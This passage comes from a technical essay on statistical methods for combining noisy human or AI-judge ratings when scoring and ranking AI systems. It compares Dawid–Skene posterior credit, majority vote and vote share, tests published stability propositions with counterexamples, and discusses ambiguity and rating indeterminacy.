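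For the three raters and systems near p = 0.5, the variance is 0.165 for posterior expected credit and 0.25 for majority vote. The measure is therefore 0.661²/0.165 for the credit, which is 2.645 when calculated from unrounded values, and 0.792²/0.25, or 2.509, for majority vote. Majority vote needs about 5 per cent more responses to distinguish two systems equally well. For example, if two systems near the middle differ by five percentage points and the evaluator wants their scores to be two standard errors apart, the credit needs about 1,210 responses from each system and majority vote about 1,275.

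No other way of using the labels can do better near p = m. The labels' likelihood shows why. If $f_1$ and $f_0$ are the probabilities of an item's labels when the response is correct and when it is incorrect, the log-likelihood of a success rate p is the sum of $\log\,(p f_1+(1-p)f_0)$ over the items. Each item's contribution to its derivative, taken at p = m, is

$$\frac{f_1-f_0}{m f_1+(1-m)f_0}=\frac{\gamma-m}{m(1-m)}$$

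The right-hand side is linear in the posterior γ, so the average posterior contains all the information in the labels about small departures from m.

*Minimising quantifier variance under prior probability shift* (Tasche, 2021) gives the general limit. The Fisher information per item, which caps the precision of any unbiased estimate, equals the variance of the posterior divided by $p^2(1-p)^2$, where the posterior is calculated from the true rate $p$. At $p = m = 0.5$ this is 0.1653/0.0625, or 2.645, and the credit achieves exactly this value.

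Further from the pooled rate, pooled credit is no longer the best statistic. At p = 0.9, with m still 0.5, the limit is 5.80, while pooled credit reaches 4.59 and majority vote 4.19. Pooled credit still beats majority vote but needs 26 per cent more responses than the best method.

### When the raters are better, worse or unequal

The 5 per cent gain is for one panel. The table shows the same calculation for other panels, again with m = 0.5 and known accuracies. The first figure in each pair is for posterior expected credit and the second is for majority vote.

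| Raters | Slopes | Scores when p = 0.9 | Extra responses majority vote needs near p = m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three at 60% | 0.111, 0.296 | 0.545, 0.618 | 27% |
| Three at 80% | 0.661, 0.792 | 0.765, 0.817 | 5% |
| Seven at 80% | 0.890, 0.933 | 0.856, 0.873 | 2% |
| Three at 95% | 0.972, 0.986 | 0.889, 0.894 | 0.1% |
| Two at 60%, one at 90% | 0.651, 0.584 | 0.760, 0.734 | 91% |

On the last panel, the one from the worked E-step, the credit beats majority vote on both counts. Majority vote lets the two weaker raters overrule the best one, and it would need nearly twice as many responses as the credit. Almost all of this gain comes from modelling the raters rather than from averaging. The hard Dawid–Skene label always matches the best rater's rating, which gives it a slope of 0.8 and a score of 0.82 for the 90 per cent system. It would need less than 2 per cent more responses than the credit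 near p = m.

Averaging matters more when the prior is lopsided and the raters are weak. If 90 per cent of all responses are correct and three raters are each 60 per cent accurate, the posterior probability of "correct" is still 0.73 after three votes for "incorrect". Hard labelling therefore marks every response correct and gives every system a score of 1. Posterior expected credit has a slope of only 0.047, but it can still rank the systems if there are enough responses.

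Pooling can also rank systems in the wrong order, for example when they have different raters. Suppose three raters who are 80 per cent accurate label system X, which is right 90 per cent of the time, and three who are 95 per cent accurate label system Y, which is right 80 per cent of the time. With a pooled prior of 0.5, X scores 0.765 and Y scores 0.792, so the worse system ranks higher however many responses there are. Majority vote ranks them correctly, at 0.817 and 0.796, but it would also get the order wrong if the panels differed more in accuracy.

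With three levels, the order of the systems can be wrong even if they all have the same raters. An extreme example is a panel that always recognises incorrect responses but cannot tell partly correct ones from correct ones. If the pool contains equal numbers of those two levels, every correct or partly correct response gets a credit of 0.75. A system whose responses are all partly correct should score 0.5 but scores 0.75. A system with 60 per cent correct and 40 per cent incorrect responses should score 0.6 but scores 0.45. The two-level line does not cover this case. Tasche's 2014 paper replaces it with a matrix, in which the average probability of each level depends on the system's whole mix of levels.

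### A separate prior for each system

The natural remedy is to keep one confusion matrix per rater but estimate a separate prior for each system. In the M-step, the evaluator averages the posteriors over each system's responses instead of the whole pool, and the next E-step uses that average as the prior for those responses. For the 90 per cent system and the three 80 per cent raters, the average credit starts at 0.765 and rises to 0.848, 0.878 and 0.890, approaching 0.90. When the loop stops, the average posterior equals the system's prior, so with two levels the system score is the maximum likelihood estimate of p.

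This is the same problem as estimating prevalence, the share of positive cases in a new dataset, from a classifier's output. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) discusses "probability estimation & average", the direct counterpart of pooled credit. This method is correct if cases that look alike are equally likely to be positive in the old and new data. Under the Dawid–Skene model, that condition fails when systems differ in quality. With the three 80 per cent raters, a 2-to-1 vote for "correct" implies a 0.97 probability that the output is correct if the system is right 90 per cent of the time, and 0.31 if it is right 10 per cent of the time. A pooled prior of 0.5 gives 0.80 in both cases.

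Tasche (2017), in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift*, argues that an estimator of prevalence should at least give the exact answer when it has data on the whole population. He finds that the EM method, which estimates a new prior for each dataset, passes this test, as does the simpler method of inverting the straight line for hard labels. In the three-rater example, the evaluator would subtract 0.104 from the majority-vote score of 0.817 and divide by 0.792 to get 0.90. The same correction for the credit is m + (score − m)/s.

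Researchers already use this inversion with AI judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both describe it, with the judge's error rates estimated from items that have known answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out two weaknesses. First, dividing by a small slope magnifies the noise. With three 60 per cent raters, for instance, an error of 0.02 in the majority-vote score becomes 0.07 after the correction. Second, using one set of error rates for several systems assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on all of them. System-specific priors in the Dawid–Skene model also depend on that assumption.

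They can also be unstable when a system has few responses. Suppose the three 80 per cent raters label ten responses and vote 3 to 0 for "correct" on six, 2 to 1 for it on three and 2 to 1 against it on one. Pooled credit with a prior of 0.5 gives the system 0.85. A system-specific prior without smoothing rises to 1, so even the response that two of the three raters rejected gets full credit. If the evaluator smooths the prior by adding one imaginary response at each level, it settles at 0.88 and the average credit at 0.95.

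Weak raters make the problem worse. Tasche (2021) calculates the approximate standard deviation of the maximum likelihood estimate for 100 items when the true prevalence is 20 per cent. The standard deviation is 0.20 if a random positive case outscores a random negative one 64 per cent of the time, 0.057 if it does so 92 per cent of the time, and 0.040 if the two groups hardly overlap. At 0.20, the estimate is nearly useless. Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025), in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, deal with this uncertainty by keeping a full distribution for each dataset's prevalence. Their method uses labelled data to learn how the classifier behaves, whereas a Dawid–Skene fit has to infer the raters' accuracies along with the prevalence.

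Separate priors are also open to an objection in principle, because two identical responses with identical votes get different credits if they come from different systems. This would be unfair in a contest between single answers. It is easier to defend when the credits are used only to estimate each system's average, since a system's other responses are evidence about that average. An evaluator could use separate priors to score systems and a pooled prior to judge individual responses.

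### Ranking by score or by expected rank

Sorting systems by their posterior mean scores may not give the best ranking, even after an evaluator removes the bias. Laird and Louis (1989), in *Empirical Bayes Ranking Methods*, proposed estimating the ranks themselves. An evaluator can do this by calculating each system's posterior expected rank, which is the average of its possible ranks weighted by their posterior probabilities.

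Suppose the evaluator knows that system B has a success rate of 0.70 and system C a rate of 0.65. System A has few ratings, and its rate is 0.90 with probability 0.4 or 0.60 with probability 0.6. A has the highest mean, 0.72. But its expected rank is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3, or 2.2, while B's is 1.4 and C's is 2.4. The best order depends on the aim:

| Aim | Best order |
|---|---|
| Put the highest expected success rates at the top | A, B, C |
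| Minimise the squared error of the ranks | B, A, C |
| Put as few pairs as possible in the wrong order | B, C, A |

The results differ because ranks ignore the size of the gaps. The chance that A's rate is 0.90 raises its mean a lot, but A cannot rank higher than first. An evaluator who wants to pick one system to use should choose A, but one who wants a high expected tau-b should compare the systems in pairs, and A is more likely than not to be worse than both B and C.

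*Consistency of Ranking Estimators* (Kenney, 2019) describes posterior expected rank as the method that minimises the expected number of misranked pairs. This is not always true. In the example, ranking by posterior expected rank gets 1.0 pairs wrong on average, while the order B, C, A gets 0.8 wrong.

Shen and Louis (1998), in *Triple‐goal estimates in two‐stage hierarchical models*, warn that posterior means can also misrepresent how the true values are distributed. When a model treats the systems as draws from a common population, the means are too close together because each one moves towards the population average. Unlike the similar effect of a pooled prior on the items, this shrinkage fades as the number of responses per system grows.

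The choice between means and expected ranks matters most when some scores are much less certain than others. *Targeted Parameter Estimation for Robust Empirical Bayes Ranking* (Henderson and Hartman, 2025) shows how unequal standard errors can change the order. In MT-Bench, every system has the same number of responses, so the two methods would probably agree on most pairs. To calculate expected ranks, an evaluator would need to run a full Bayesian fit instead of EM, rank the systems within each draw, and average the ranks.

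## Theory: what is proved about stable rankings

The straight-line formulas show how far a system's score is from its true success rate, but not how much a ranking depends on who the raters are. Bonagiri and colleagues formally define ranking stability and give two propositions about it, one against majority vote and one in favour of posterior expected credit.

### The definition

Let R be the full set of raters and S a scoring method. An evaluator ranks the systems using all the raters, draws a random subset R′ of a fixed size, ranks the systems again using only that subset's ratings, and calculates tau-b between the two rankings. Ranking stability is the average over all subsets of that size:

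$$\text{Stability}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{R'}\big[\tau_b(\mathrm{rank}(S_R),\,\mathrm{rank}(S_{R'}))\big]$$

A value of 1 means that every subset reproduces the full ranking.

Stability figures are comparable only if the subsets are the same size. A subset that includes every rater gives a stability of 1 for any method, and one that leaves out a single rater comes close. For example, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of experts' aesthetic judgements, had five raters compare works in pairs. The average correlation with the full panel's ranking was 0.975 when one rater was removed and 0.860 when only one was left.

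*Contrastive ESA* (2026), a study of how people rate translations, also calculates an average tau-b, but over random subsets of the data. This measures how much the ranking depends on the choice of texts, which can matter a lot even if the choice of raters hardly does.

Averaging over pairs of systems can hide errors in the one comparison people care about. With six systems there are 15 pairs. If every subset ranks 14 of them correctly but orders the top two at random, tau-b still averages 0.93. For this reason, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues use a stricter measure in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024). They simulate pairs of studies and count how often the second study agrees with every statistically significant difference in the first. They tried about a dozen measures, including average Kendall's tau, and all led to the same advice on study design.

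### Proposition 1: majority vote is unstable

Proposition 1 is that majority vote has a stability below 1 whenever a single vote decides the full panel's label on at least one item. The proof sketch has four steps:

1. A random subset may leave out a decisive rater, which changes the item's majority label.
2. The new label changes the system's score.
3. If another system's score is close enough, the ranking changes.
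4. This has a positive probability, so the average tau-b is below 1.

The third step needs a condition that the proposition omits. Suppose five raters label ten items from each of two systems. All five call every item from system A correct. They call nine of system B's items incorrect and split 3 to 2 in favour of "correct" on the tenth. Majority vote gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0.1. If one rater drops out, the vote on the split item becomes 3 to 1 or 2 to 2, so B's score is between 0 and 0.1, depending on how the evaluator treats ties. A still scores 1. No subset of four or fewer raters reverses the ranking, so the stability is exactly 1 and the proposition is false as stated.

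The proposition also needs the gaps between systems to be small enough for the changed labels to close them, a condition Bonagiri and colleagues mention only in their sketch. Real data may well meet it. On MT-Bench, the majority-vote scores of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo are 0.791 and 0.781, a difference of one and a half credits over 160 items.

Small gaps make other rules unstable too. Suppose that A and B each have nine unanimously correct items and one split item. Raters 1, 2 and 3 call B's split item correct and A's incorrect, while raters 4 and 5 say the opposite. B ranks first with the full panel. Of the ten possible trios, the three that include both rater 4 and rater 5 put A first, so the stability is 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4. The result is the same for majority vote, for vote share, and for posterior expected credit if the raters are equally accurate, because all three rules give more credit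 to the split item that more raters call correct.

Majority vote can be more stable than vote share. Suppose four raters agree on every item and call three of A's five items and two of B's five items correct, while a fifth rater calls all of A's items incorrect and all of B's correct. Majority vote puts A first, at 0.6 to 0.4, with all five raters and with any four of them. Vote share puts B first, at 0.52 to 0.48, but puts A first if the fifth rater is left out, so its stability is 0.6. A fitted Dawid–Skene model would probably give the fifth rater little weight, but that benefit would come from modelling the raters, not from using a smoother credit.

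Sorting is another source of instability, besides the majority threshold. Liang, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems*, point out that a very small change in scores can reverse the order of two items whose scores are close. Their method returns a set of possible rankings when scores are nearly tied. They choose the set so that, for most data points, removing the point gives a new set that shares at least one ranking with the old one. An evaluator who used this method might leave the order of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo open.

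### Proposition 2: posterior expected credit becomes stable

Proposition 2 shows that as a fixed pool of raters labels more and more items, the largest difference between any system's score from R and its score from R′ shrinks to zero. It also shows that if no two systems have the same score in the limit, the probability that R and R′ give identical rankings approaches 1, and so does the stability.

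The argument is that with enough items, the estimated prior and confusion matrices approach their true values whichever set of raters the evaluator uses. The scores depend smoothly on those estimates and average over many items, so the choice of raters should stop mattering. It rests on four assumptions:

- The Dawid–Skene model is correct, including its independent errors and its single prior for all items.
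- The model is identifiable, which means that only one set of parameter values fits the labels that an unlimited number of items would produce.
- The estimates from EM approach those values as the number of items grows.
- No two systems have the same limiting score.

Identifiability has to hold for the subset as well as for the full panel. With two levels, two raters can produce four combinations of labels, which give three independent frequencies. The model has five unknowns (the prior and two accuracies for each rater), so many different sets of values fit equally well. Three raters give seven independent frequencies for seven unknowns. The proposition therefore does not generally apply to subsets of two raters. It also does not generally apply to MSLR, a set of medical summary ratings that Bonagiri and colleagues reanalyse, because MSLR has only two raters.

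Raters also need to rate some of the same items. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019) prove in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* that a rater's confusion matrix can be recovered from the labels given by pairs of raters, even if no one labels every item. The rater must share items with several others, and for each level, at least one of those others must rarely assign it to items that belong at a different level. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest assigning items so that every pair of raters has some in common.

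The assumption about EM is harder to check, because EM may stop at a local maximum. In *Spectral Methods meet EM*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014) prove that EM recovers the labels and confusion matrices at a nearly optimal rate if it starts from estimates calculated by splitting the raters into three groups. They assume that the average rater in each group is more likely to give the correct label than any particular wrong one. *STABLEVAL* starts EM from majority labels and near-identity matrices, so this proof does not cover it.

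### Scores can differ while the ranking settles

The shared prior causes a deeper problem, because if every system's items really came from it, all the systems would be equally good and their scores would approach the same value, leaving nothing to rank. If the systems differ, the prior can describe the whole pool of items but not each system's share of it, and the straight-line formula applies. With two levels and the same mix of raters for every system, a system's score approaches m + s(p − m), where p is its success rate, m is the pooled rate, and the slope s depends on the raters.

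Take four systems with success rates of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, so that m is 0.5. Seven raters, each 80 per cent accurate, label every item, and R′ contains three of them. With known accuracies and an unlimited number of items, the scores are:

| True success rate | Credit, seven raters | Credit, three raters | Majority vote, seven raters | Majority vote, three raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.856 | 0.765 | 0.873 | 0.817 |
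| 0.6 | 0.589 | 0.566 | 0.593 | 0.579 |
| 0.4 | 0.411 | 0.434 | 0.407 | 0.421 |
| 0.1 | 0.144 | 0.235 | 0.127 | 0.183 |

The best system's credit score differs by 0.09 between the two sets of raters, and adding more items will not remove this difference. The first part of Proposition 2 therefore fails for systems of different quality. The second part still holds, because both lines slope upwards and so put the systems in the same order.

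Majority vote's ranking settles for the same reason. Its line slopes upwards if every rater says "correct" more often about correct items than about incorrect ones. Majority vote does not require an identifiable model or a successful EM fit. The two propositions make the rules look more different than they are, because Proposition 1 covers majority vote on a fixed dataset, while Proposition 2 covers posterior expected credit with unlimited items.

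### When two systems are equally good

Proposition 2 excludes ties in the limit, and near-ties are where the choice of rule affects stability. Suppose two systems both have a success rate of 0.5, equal to the pooled rate. Let ρ be the correlation between the credits that two panels give to the same item. With many items, the expected tau-b between the panels' rankings of the two systems is

$$E[\tau_b]\approx\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\rho$$

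The number of items does not appear, so collecting more items does not make the order more stable. The table shows the result for raters who are 80 per cent accurate. The first column of figures follows the definition by Bonagiri and colleagues, in which the smaller panel is part of the larger one. The second is for two panels with no raters in common.

| Rule | Three raters against all seven | Three raters against three others |
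|---|---|---|
| Posterior expected credit | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Majority vote | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Vote share | 0.69 | 0.43 |

The hard Dawid–Skene label matches the majority label here, so averaging over the posterior gains 0.05 in the first comparison and 0.03 in the second. Vote share is the most stable rule by the formal definition, but it no longer leads when the panels are separate. Bonagiri and colleagues do not include vote share in their experiments. A higher stability figure doesn't make the ranking more accurate in this example, since neither system is better than the other.

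No theorem establishes how much more stable posterior expected credit is than majority vote or the hard label when the number of items is realistic, the confusion matrices are estimated, and the systems are close but not equal. Measuring the difference requires simulations and real ratings.

The limit in Proposition 2 also doesn't help an evaluator decide how to divide a fixed number of ratings among items. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves that the best way to find the better of two yes-or-no classifiers is to collect one noisy label for each of many items. For raters who are 80 per cent accurate, the earlier measure, squared slope divided by variance, is also higher with one rater per item. It is 1.44 per rating, compared with 0.88 for posterior expected credit and 0.84 for majority vote with three raters per item. Riley and colleagues also got more stable rankings by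 rating more documents once than by rating half as many twice. But if each item has only one rater, the Dawid–Skene model has no agreement from which to estimate accuracy.

### When systems have different raters

The rankings in the four-system example stabilize because every system has the same mix of raters, so all the systems lie on one line. If the mix differs, each system has its own line, and leaving out raters can flatten one line more than another.

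Suppose seven raters who are 80 per cent accurate label outputs from system X, which is right 90 per cent of the time, and three others who are 95 per cent accurate label outputs from system Y, which is right 80 per cent of the time. With known accuracies and a pooled prior of 0.5, X scores 0.856 and Y scores 0.792. Drawing six of the ten raters at random leaves X with three raters and Y with all three of its own in 35 of the 210 possible subsets. In those subsets X's score drops to 0.765, below Y's, while in the others X stays first. The stability for this pair is therefore 5/6 − 1/6, or 0.67, even with unlimited items. Under majority vote, X stays first in every subset that leaves Y with at least one rater.

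A separate prior for each system would in principle solve the problem, because it removes the pull towards the pooled rate. If the accuracies were known, the first part of Proposition 2 would then hold as well.

An evaluator can also avoid the problem by having the same people rate every system. Riley and colleagues tested this by resampling nearly 140,000 ratings that professional translators gave to machine translations. With no restriction on who rates what, a lenient rater may get most of one system's outputs. Assigning all systems' translations of a document to the same rater roughly doubled stability for English to German. Giving each rater the same number of outputs from every system, but from different documents, also helped a lot, though usually less.

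### Stable but wrong

Stability measures how closely rankings agree with each other, and they can agree on the wrong order. For example, always listing the systems alphabetically gives a stability of 1. Bonagiri and colleagues accept that a stable ranking may still be biased, and Riley and colleagues warn that reducing a ranking's variance could move it further from the true ranking.

Posterior expected credit can produce a stable but wrong ranking. When X has only three of its 80 per cent raters, Y ranks first under the pooled prior, at 0.792 to 0.765, although X is the better system. Removing one of X's raters lowers X to 0.712, while removing one of Y's lowers Y to 0.769, still just above X's 0.765. All six subsets of five raters therefore give the same wrong order, so the stability is 1.

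Majority vote ranks X and Y correctly with the full panel. But if one of X's raters drops out and tied votes count as half a credit, X falls from 0.817 to 0.74, below Y's 0.796. This happens in three of the six subsets, so majority vote has a stability of 0. An evaluator who chose between the two rules by stability would pick the other rule, which ranks the systems wrongly.

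## Theory and rating studies: whether the posterior keeps real ambiguity

Bonagiri and colleagues favor averaging over the posterior for its stability and also because, they write, partial credit carries each item's ambiguity into the system scores. But the Dawid–Skene model assumes that every item has one true level, so the posterior represents uncertainty about which level that is. This uncertainty comes from having too few raters or unreliable ones. More ratings remove it, but they don't remove ambiguity in the item itself.

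### Doubt fades as raters are added

Suppose every rater is 70 per cent accurate and the two levels, correct and incorrect, are equally likely beforehand. Each vote for "correct" multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3 and each vote against divides them by the same factor. If a raters vote for "correct" and b vote against, the odds are

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}=\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{a-b}$$

The odds depend only on the difference between the two counts. A 6-to-4 split has a difference of 2, which gives odds of 5.4 to 1. A 60-to-40 split has a difference of 20, which gives odds of about 23 million to 1.

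| Votes for and against "correct" | Vote share | Posterior expected credit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 0.60 | 0.700 |
| 6 to 4 | 0.60 | 0.845 |
| 12 to 8 | 0.60 | 0.967 |
| 30 to 20 | 0.60 | 0.9998 |
| 60 to 40 | 0.60 | 0.99999996 |

With enough raters, a response that divides people 60 to 40 earns the same posterior expected credit as one that everybody calls correct. Majority vote shares this fault. If 60 per cent of all competent raters would call a response correct, its posterior expected credit averages 0.59 over random panels of three, 0.67 over panels of seven and 0.98 over panels of a hundred. The averages for the small panels are close to 0.6 only because those panels have few raters.

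Ambiguous items are harder to find when opinion is split exactly evenly, because the posterior does not settle at 0.5. In about three quarters of random panels of 100 raters, it is above 0.96 or below 0.04, depending on who happened to be on the panel. The credits still average 0.5 over many such items, so the system score isn't distorted, but the items that divided opinion can't be identified from their individual posteriors.

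Estimating the raters' accuracy from the data does not solve the problem, because the model gives each rater one confusion matrix for clear and disputed items alike. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the rate at which experts match the majority can differ between the two. The study used 500 chest X-rays on which five radiologists had marked the presence or absence of nine findings, and checked how often three other radiologists matched the majority. The three matched it 95 per cent of the time where all five agreed, but only 63 per cent where the vote was 3 to 2. A coin-toss model predicts this drop, because if each expert has a 60 per cent chance of giving the majority answer, a new expert does too.

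If 70 per cent of a dataset is as clear as the unanimous X-rays and 30 per cent is as disputed as the 3-to-2 ones, a rater's average accuracy is about 85 per cent. A 6-to-4 split gives a posterior of 0.97 at that accuracy, but only 0.74 at the 63 per cent accuracy that applies to disputed items. The shared matrix therefore makes the posterior too certain on the items that competent people dispute.

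An evaluator can check the model's assumption that each response has one true level and that all items are equally difficult. If a hundred raters are all 70 per cent accurate, about 70 should call a correct response correct, and 60 or fewer should do so only about 2 per cent of the time. A dataset with many 60-to-40 splits would therefore contradict the assumption. With seven raters the check has little power, because chance alone often produces a 4-to-3 split. Bonagiri and colleagues flag 8 per cent of MT-Bench responses as highly ambiguous and attribute this to genuine uncertainty beyond rater noise, but some of these responses may only have needed more ratings.

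### What a credit of 0.5 can mean

A response that is certainly partly correct and one with an even chance of being right or wrong both earn a credit of 0.5, so they add the same amount to the system score. However, the first needs editing and the second needs checking. The expected squared error of the credit is 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second.

Publishing the credit with a one-number measure of ambiguity is not enough. Bonagiri and colleagues describe their ambiguity measure as entropy, but the figures they tabulate equal 1 minus the highest posterior probability. Posteriors of 0.5, 0, 0.5 and of 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 have the same credit and, by the tabulated measure, the same ambiguity. The full posterior distinguishes these two cases, so an evaluator should publish it with the credit.

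Even the full posterior can mislead, because the middle level can absorb disagreement. Suppose raters label correct responses "correct" 80 per cent of the time, "partly correct" 15 per cent and "incorrect" 5 per cent, with the mirror image for incorrect responses. For partly correct responses their labels are scattered: 30 per cent "correct", 40 per cent "partly correct" and 30 per cent "incorrect". Now five raters call a response correct, five call it incorrect, and nobody calls it partly correct. With equal priors, the posterior probability of "partly correct" is

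$$\frac{0.3^{10}}{0.3^{10}+2\times0.8^5\times0.05^5}=0.97$$

When a panel of raters splits evenly, the model puts nearly all its probability on a level that no rater chose. This happens because, under the model, partly correct responses tend to produce scattered labels. A reader would need the raw votes to see that the raters disagreed.

### Vote share as a target

Machine-learning researchers often call vote share a soft label, because it replaces a single answer with proportions such as 70 per cent "cat" and 30 per cent "dog". In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) treat those proportions as the quantity to estimate. They study calibration, which requires that the answers a classifier gives with 90 per cent confidence be right 90 per cent of the time.

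In a demonstration by Tao and colleagues, data points fall into three clusters. Raters agree about the outer two and split 70 to 30 over the middle one. Tao and colleagues trained a small neural network on the majority labels, then corrected its confidence with temperature scaling, a standard method that adjusts all the confidences with one number. The correction cut the calibration error against the majority labels from 3.25 to 1.11 per cent, but raised the error against labels drawn from the raters' actual proportions from 6.26 to 9.64 per cent. The second error rose because the correction pushed the network towards full confidence in the middle cluster's majority label, which 30 per cent of raters reject.

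They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the expected error on an item does not fall, and may rise, as raters disagree more. Their best method used the raters' proportions as its target. On four benchmarks, two with simulated raters, it reduced the error against those proportions by 55 to 87 per cent compared with temperature scaling. A version of temperature scaling fitted to a single randomly chosen rating per item did as well as one fitted to the full proportions, so the approach need not require many ratings. These experiments concern majority labels, but the argument also applies to a posterior that has converged on one level, since it then works like a majority label.

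Vote share fails in the opposite situation, when raters disagree because some of them are mistaken. Suppose raters who are 70 per cent accurate check whether responses give the right date for an event. A right date gets a vote share of about 0.7 and a wrong one about 0.3, even with a thousand raters, so a system that never makes a mistake would score about 0.7. As raters are added, the posterior correctly approaches 1 for a right date and 0 for a wrong one. But it treats disagreement as rater error even when raters have real differences of opinion.

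### Plausibilities

Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, separate the two kinds of uncertainty by adding a layer to the model. Each item has its own distribution over labels, for example 60 per cent "correct" and 40 per cent "incorrect". They call the probabilities in this distribution plausibilities and write them as λ. Nobody observes λ, so the ratings b yield a posterior over its possible values, which is a distribution over distributions. The probability of label y is an average over those values:

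$$p(y\mid b)=\int p(y\mid\lambda)\,p(\lambda\mid b)\,d\lambda$$

The spread of the posterior for λ shows what Stutz and colleagues call annotation uncertainty, which more or better raters can reduce. The position of λ shows inherent uncertainty. If λ is near (0.6, 0.4), the item is ambiguous, and more ratings will generally not change that.

They summarise annotation uncertainty by drawing many values of λ and recording which label comes top in each draw. The share of draws won by the most frequent winner is the annotation certainty. With a flat prior and every vote counted once, the earlier splits give:

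| Votes for and against "correct" | Mean plausibility of "correct" | Standard deviation | Annotation certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 4 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| 60 to 40 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.98 |

The additional raters make it nearly certain that "correct" is the more popular label, but its plausibility stays near 0.6. Averaging credit over the plausibilities would give 0.58 and 0.60, almost the same as vote share. The extra layer adds a measure of how precisely the panel has determined that share.

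However, Stutz and colleagues use one reliability setting for the whole panel instead of a confusion matrix for each rater, so a worker who answers "relevant" to everything would count as much as a careful one, just as under vote share. They treat this setting as a free parameter rather than estimating it, and report how the results change as it varies.

Stutz and colleagues tried the method on CIFAR10-H, a set of small photographs. About 50 people had sorted each photograph into one of ten categories. Annotation certainty was below 0.99 for 178 images. Because each image had so many raters, they think the images themselves probably caused the lower certainty.

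The main case study by Stutz and colleagues is the classification of skin conditions from photographs. Each expert ranks the possible conditions, and the usual procedure turns these lists into weights and takes the top condition as the truth. Stutz and colleagues replaced this step with two statistical models of how experts produce such lists. They found significant uncertainty about the true condition in a large part of the dataset, and the usual procedure severely overestimated how well the classifiers performed. Measured performance also changed by several percentage points depending on how reliable the experts were assumed to be, enough to affect which classifier one would select. In some cases, even the level of medical risk was unclear from the ratings.

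### When raters would accept more than one answer

Plausibilities still start from the labels that raters chose. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out that a rater who finds two answers equally reasonable usually has to pick one. They use the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a rater may consider several ratings correct, and they propose asking each rater for a response set of every answer they find reasonable.

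Their main theorem breaks the observed labels on item i into three parts:

$$O_i=F_i\,(E_i\,\theta_i^*)$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ gives the shares of raters who would endorse each response set after careful thought. The matrix $E_i$ contains the probabilities of slips, and $F_i$ contains the probabilities of picking each answer from a given set. $O_i$ is the resulting distribution of forced choices, which gives the expected vote shares. The theorem assumes that all raters of an item have the same slip and pick probabilities.

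Three very different panels can produce the same 60-to-40 vote on a yes-or-no question:

| Raters' considered view | Source of the 60-to-40 vote | Would accept "yes" | Would accept "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% accept only "yes", 40% only "no" | Real disagreement | 60% | 40% |
| Everyone accepts both | Raters pick "yes" 60% of the time | 100% | 100% |
| Everyone accepts only "yes" | Raters slip 40% of the time | 100% | 0% |

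That item's votes don't distinguish the three cases. Vote share gives the right credit in the first case, and the posterior does in the third. In the second, both answers deserve full credit, but neither rule gives it to both.

To see whether this matters in practice, Guerdan and colleagues studied how evaluators choose AI judges. They built 11 rating tasks on properties such as relevance, fluency, factual consistency and toxicity, and asked each AI judge ten times per item for a forced choice and for a response set. They then selected the best judge by each of several measures of agreement with human raters, and checked how well each selected judge filtered out the outputs that people would filter out and estimated how common a property is.

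The judges resolved indeterminacy very differently. On the fluency of summaries, the chance that a judge who picked the negative answer would also accept the positive one ranged from 0.10 to 0.53. Selecting a judge by forced choices could therefore lead to large errors; in one comparison on that task, the selected judge misestimated the share of fluent summaries by 28 percentage points more than the best available judge did. The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), covers nine AI models and reports that judges selected by the standard approach performed up to 31 per cent worse than those selected with response sets.

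The datasets contained only forced choices from people, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated the human response sets, varying the chance of a hidden second answer over the range they had measured in the AI judges. The experiments therefore show how large the error could be if people resemble the judges in this respect, but they don't measure its actual size. Collecting both forced choices and response sets for just 100 items was enough to recover most of the benefit, so the remedy looks practical. Guerdan and colleagues also advise evaluators to remove indeterminacy from the task where they can, for instance by adding a clearly defined "maybe" option.

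No method here covers every case. Guerdan and colleagues model raters who accept several answers but assume that all raters make mistakes equally often. Dawid and Skene let error rates vary between raters but assume that each rater has only one answer in mind.

### Contested items as a test of AI judges

If several answers to an item are defensible, agreement with one combined label is a poor measure of who judges well. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for AI judges in software engineering. The study used 1,163 summaries of code, 400 descriptions of code changes and 124 code snippets rated for readability, and grouped these items by how closely human raters agreed. The group with the least consensus held 3 to 12 per cent of the summaries, depending on the criterion and programming language, but 45 to 50 per cent of the change descriptions.

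Comparing AI judges with the median human rating can exaggerate their advantage over people on contested items. He and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. In ratings of how well contested descriptions explained the reason for a change, GPT-4 reached 0.63 against the median human rating, while people reached only 0.40 with one another. The median is easier to match than another person's rating because it smooths out individual quirks. When He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the other five, the human figure rose to 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead was not statistically significant. When they compared GPT-4 directly with individual raters, it kept a small but significant lead of 0.07.

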